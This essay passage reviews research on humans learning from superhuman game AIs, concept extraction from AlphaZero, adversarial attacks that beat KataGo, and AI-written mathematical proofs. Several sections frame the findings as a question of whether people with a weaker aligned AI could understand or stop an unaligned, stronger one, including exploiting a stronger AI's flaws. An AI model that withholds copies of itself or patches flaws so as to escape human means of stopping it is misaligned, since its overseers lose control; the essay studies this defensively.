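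Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, measured the improvement in a wider group of 1,241 professionals, using 749,190 of their moves from 2015 to 2019. Before the first strong program became public, the average move was 2.47 percentage points worse than the program's best choice. Afterwards the gap shrank by 0.756 points, or about 30%. Players chose the program's favourite move more often and made fewer mistakes of ten points or more. Younger players improved more than older ones, and less skilled professionals improved more than the best.

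Since tournaments forbid players to use programs during a game, the improvement must have come from what they had learned. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) describes a 13-year-old professional who broke that rule and later confessed to using a program in an online match. Her average gap over the first 50 moves was 1.02 points in that match, compared with 2.35 in her other 51 games. Letting a program choose some of her moves cut her gap by more than half, a bigger reduction than most professionals had achieved through years of study.

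Learning from the same few programs may also make players more alike. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) found in *The dual edges of AI* that AI advanced professionals' knowledge of Go but reduced the diversity of their play. This is compatible with the rise in new moves, because many players can adopt the same new move. If human groups all learned from one leading AI, they would be less likely to discover anything it had missed.

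An AI system can be a useful teacher without being superhuman. Choi and colleagues cite research by Gaessler and Piezunka on the chess computers that became available in western Europe from 1977 and in the Soviet Union from 1989. These computers were still weaker than the best humans, but they helped less skilled players who had few people to practise against.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to chess grandmasters

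Go professionals had to infer the programs' knowledge for themselves. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract such knowledge directly from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without human games.

When AlphaZero chooses a move, it explores many possible continuations. At each position along the way, its neural network produces a long list of numbers, *z*. The researchers compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred with ones it rejected, and looked for a list of weights, *v*, that gave a higher total on the preferred line:

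*v* · *z*(preferred) ≥ *v* · *z*(rejected), at every step.

They chose the *v* with the smallest sum of absolute weights, which tends to leave most of the weights at zero and so picks out something specific. They call each such *v* a concept. It represents something AlphaZero's plan increases, such as the activity of its pieces, though people may have no name for it.

The researchers then removed concepts that would be useless to teach. They took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that seldom agreed with the final version on positions involving the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They also checked whether they could reconstruct each remaining concept more accurately from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games, and discarded the 27.1% of those that failed, leaving fewer than two in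 every 100 of the concepts they had before the two tests.

Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, four grandmasters who have all held world championship titles, tried to learn the remaining concepts. Each first tried to solve about four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

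| Grandmaster | Puzzles solved before the lesson | New puzzles solved after it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one lesson, a quiet bishop move tempts the opponent to push a pawn. This weakens the opponent's king so much that AlphaZero can later give up its queen for two less valuable pieces and still have the better position. Without that pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the first four puzzles and two of the last four.

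The sample is very small. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report that the average gain was statistically significant, but a cruder test is less conclusive. If a rise and a fall were equally likely, ten changes would split at least as unevenly as eight to two about 11% of the time. The study also had no control group that tried both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's answers. The grandmasters may have learned only to look for strange moves, although players of their strength do that anyway. The researchers describe the result as a proof of concept.

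Some grandmasters learned AlphaZero's ideas without learning when to trust them. Schut and colleagues describe a concept in which AlphaZero values space and active pieces more than recovering a lost pawn. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but rejected its move in a similar position afterwards. Grandmasters also often mentioned the right move in their notes on the final puzzles but played a different one.

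Some of AlphaZero's ideas may be less useful to a person, even one who understands them. AlphaZero can play into complicated positions because it can calculate what follows, while a grandmaster with limited time may sensibly prefer a safer move that is slightly worse in theory. A player who copied the queen sacrifice might reach a position that only AlphaZero could win.

The method also needed complete access to AlphaZero. The researchers could read its internal numbers, inspect the lines of play it rejected, and experiment on an earlier version of it to find out which of its ideas were teachable. People with a weaker aligned AI could use that AI in place of the earlier version, but only if they had obtained the leader's parameters.

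### How far the best players still fall short

Professionals have trained with superhuman Go programs for almost ten years. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, tested the results of that training in three games against KataGo, one of the strongest programs. People can no longer compete with the best programs on equal terms, so the organisers gave him a handicap meant to make the match roughly even (Go Magic, *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo*, 2026).

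Shin Jin-seo began each game against the Go AI KataGo with two extra stones, worth a lead of about 17 points according to the Chinese newspaper report *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026). He had five hours of thinking time per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during his turn. He lost the first game badly and won the second by 4.5 points. He won the third by 11.5 points, according to the Korean journalist 강 in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026).

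Even in the games he won, he finished with a smaller lead than he started with. KataGo gained about 12 or 13 points on him in the second game and five or six in the third. These margins are only a rough guide to skill, because a player who is ahead will often give up points for safety. He planned to do this in the second game, playing a long opening sequence that filled part of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up.

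The Chinese report also describes a psychological difficulty. A human opponent who starts a fight or neglects a weak group of stones may be making a mistake, but when a top program does so, the player can be almost certain that it has an answer ready. People therefore tend to avoid fights and try to preserve the lead that the handicap gave them, which is far from matching the program by playing as it does.

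In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026), Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues tried to measure how complicated a position professionals are willing to play. They treated the board as a network of stone groups and disputed areas. Two of these are strongly linked if a stone placed at random tends to change the prospects of both. They then calculated the network's largest eigenvalue, which is high when many parts of the board depend on one another. For example, four groups give a value of 0.1 if they form two separate pairs with links of strength 0.1, and 0.3 if every group is linked to every other at that strength.

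By this measure, professional games have become more complicated since about 2008, with the sharpest rise around 2016 to 2019, and are now nearly as complicated as those a strong program plays against itself. The increase began eight years before AlphaGo, when weaker programs were improving, so AlphaGo cannot have caused all of it. Complexity is also not the same as skill. Beginners play some of the most complicated games because they fight over everything, and among ranked players, stronger ones play simpler games. It is therefore unlikely that professionals' games became more complicated just because the players were getting better.

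Professionals seem to have learned to enter such positions without fully learning to handle them. In games that were still close, their error rate rose steadily through the late middle game, while programs' error rate stayed low. Cerioli and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to the limits of human working memory, which holds only a few things at once.

They did not test that explanation, and there is another. Openings repeat from game to game, so a player can learn a good response and reuse it. Middle-game positions hardly ever repeat, and what a player learns from one may not apply to the next. In that case, better teaching might still help. But working memory seems the more likely obstacle, because players have had almost unlimited access to the programs for years. Even so, Shin Jin-seo still needed a large handicap despite having far more time to think. Chess offers similar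 evidence. Grandmasters have trained with superhuman engines for over two decades, and none of them could expect to win an even match against a top engine today.

The programs have improved during this time as well. Professionals who matched AlphaGo's 2016 standard would still be behind the current KataGo.

### A trick that beat a stronger program

People have beaten the Go program KataGo without a handicap by copying a different program. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained a program solely to defeat KataGo. It played a great many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and kept whatever made KataGo blunder. It eventually won more than 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo, but otherwise played so badly that human amateurs could beat it.

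In Go, a player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker's main trick is to build a small group and lure KataGo into surrounding it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The attacker then loosely surrounds the ring. KataGo wrongly treats the ring as safe and plays elsewhere until the ring can't be saved.

One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick and used it to beat KataGo and another leading program, Leela Zero, while each was searching about 100,000 possibilities per move. The researcher also won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a popular Go server, and beat it once after giving it nine extra stones, whereas Shin Jin-seo, a far better player, needed to receive two.

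Several things made the trick easy to copy. It consists of a few steps that a person can describe and recognise on the board. It does not require precise calculation, because the attacker has dozens of moves to complete it. A learner can also tell at once whether it has worked. Above all, the attacker does not need to be better than KataGo at Go, only to know about one mistake that KataGo keeps making. Learning the trick did not bring people any closer to KataGo in ability, and it would not work against a competent human, who would see the danger to the ring.

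KataGo's developer tried to remove the weakness by adding examples of the attack to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that researchers then trained a new attacker that won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version. The developer added that attacker's games to the training, but another new attacker won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 possibilities per move. The new attacks also used rings, but with different shapes inside them.

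Retraining made the weakness harder to exploit but did not eliminate it. Programs achieved these later wins, and a person who wanted to repeat them would have to learn a new pattern after each round of retraining.

The KataGo case is the most encouraging one for people with a weaker aligned AI. Their AI might find a flaw in a much stronger one and write instructions that people could follow to exploit it. But the researchers could play against a copy of KataGo as often as they liked, and it never learned from its defeats. An unaligned AI would probably not provide such a copy, and one that could update itself might correct the flaw after its first serious loss. People might get only one chance to exploit the flaw, so they would do better to save it for stopping the AI than to use it for a small gain.

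### Proofs that people can use without understanding

In mathematics, people can benefit from an AI's work without learning how the AI does it. If an AI writes a proof in a language such as Lean, a small, well-tested program can check that every step follows from the ones before. Mathematicians still have to read the statement and its definitions to make sure the AI has proved what they think it has. They can then use the theorem in their own work without following the argument.

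OpenAI's 2026 proof of the Unique Games Conjecture shows how valuable a bare result can be. In 2002, the computer scientist Subhash Khot considered large collections of constraints, each linking two unknowns so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. He conjectured that it is NP-hard to distinguish collections in which some solution satisfies almost every constraint from those in which no solution satisfies more than a few. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as a large family of scheduling, routing and other problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

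Researchers had already worked out many consequences of the conjecture. One concerns dividing a network into two parts so that as many links as possible run between them. A fast method always achieves at least 87.8% of the best possible number, and guaranteeing a noticeably higher share was known to be NP-hard if the conjecture was true. Once the conjecture was proved, researchers could conclude that looking for a better method was probably a waste of time, even if they didn't understand the proof.

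The programme committee of STOC 2027, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee now requires a video in which an author explains the work.

A finished proof leaves out most of the know-how needed to produce the next one, as does a copied file of parameters. If the AI stopped sharing its work, mathematicians would keep every theorem they had received but go back to finding new ones at roughly their old speed.

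Experts can learn from an AI's proof if they put in the effort. Aaronson, in *Podcast about the Topic*, writes that the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz studied the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture with Khot, Johan Håstad, Dor Minzer and other colleagues, and with help from OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. By late October 2026 she probably understood it as well as anyone and had given two lectures on it. She then planned a two-hour technical talk, the first hour of which would cover the older ideas listeners needed.

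So people could understand at least one of the AI's major proofs, though those who did were among the world's leading specialists in the subject and had an AI to help them. People could also fall behind even if every proof were comprehensible. Suppose a team of specialists needs three weeks to master a major proof, and an AI produces one every day. After a year the team could use all 365 theorems, but it would know the ideas behind only about 17 of them, or fewer than 5%.

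Nobody seems to have studied systematically what mathematicians take from AI proofs into their own work. A mathematician who can explain an AI's argument in a lecture may still be unable to prove anything she could not have proved before. Researchers could test this with an experiment like the chess study. They could give mathematicians unsolved or unfamiliar problems, have some study a related AI proof and others a human one, and then compare how the two groups do on new problems without AI help.
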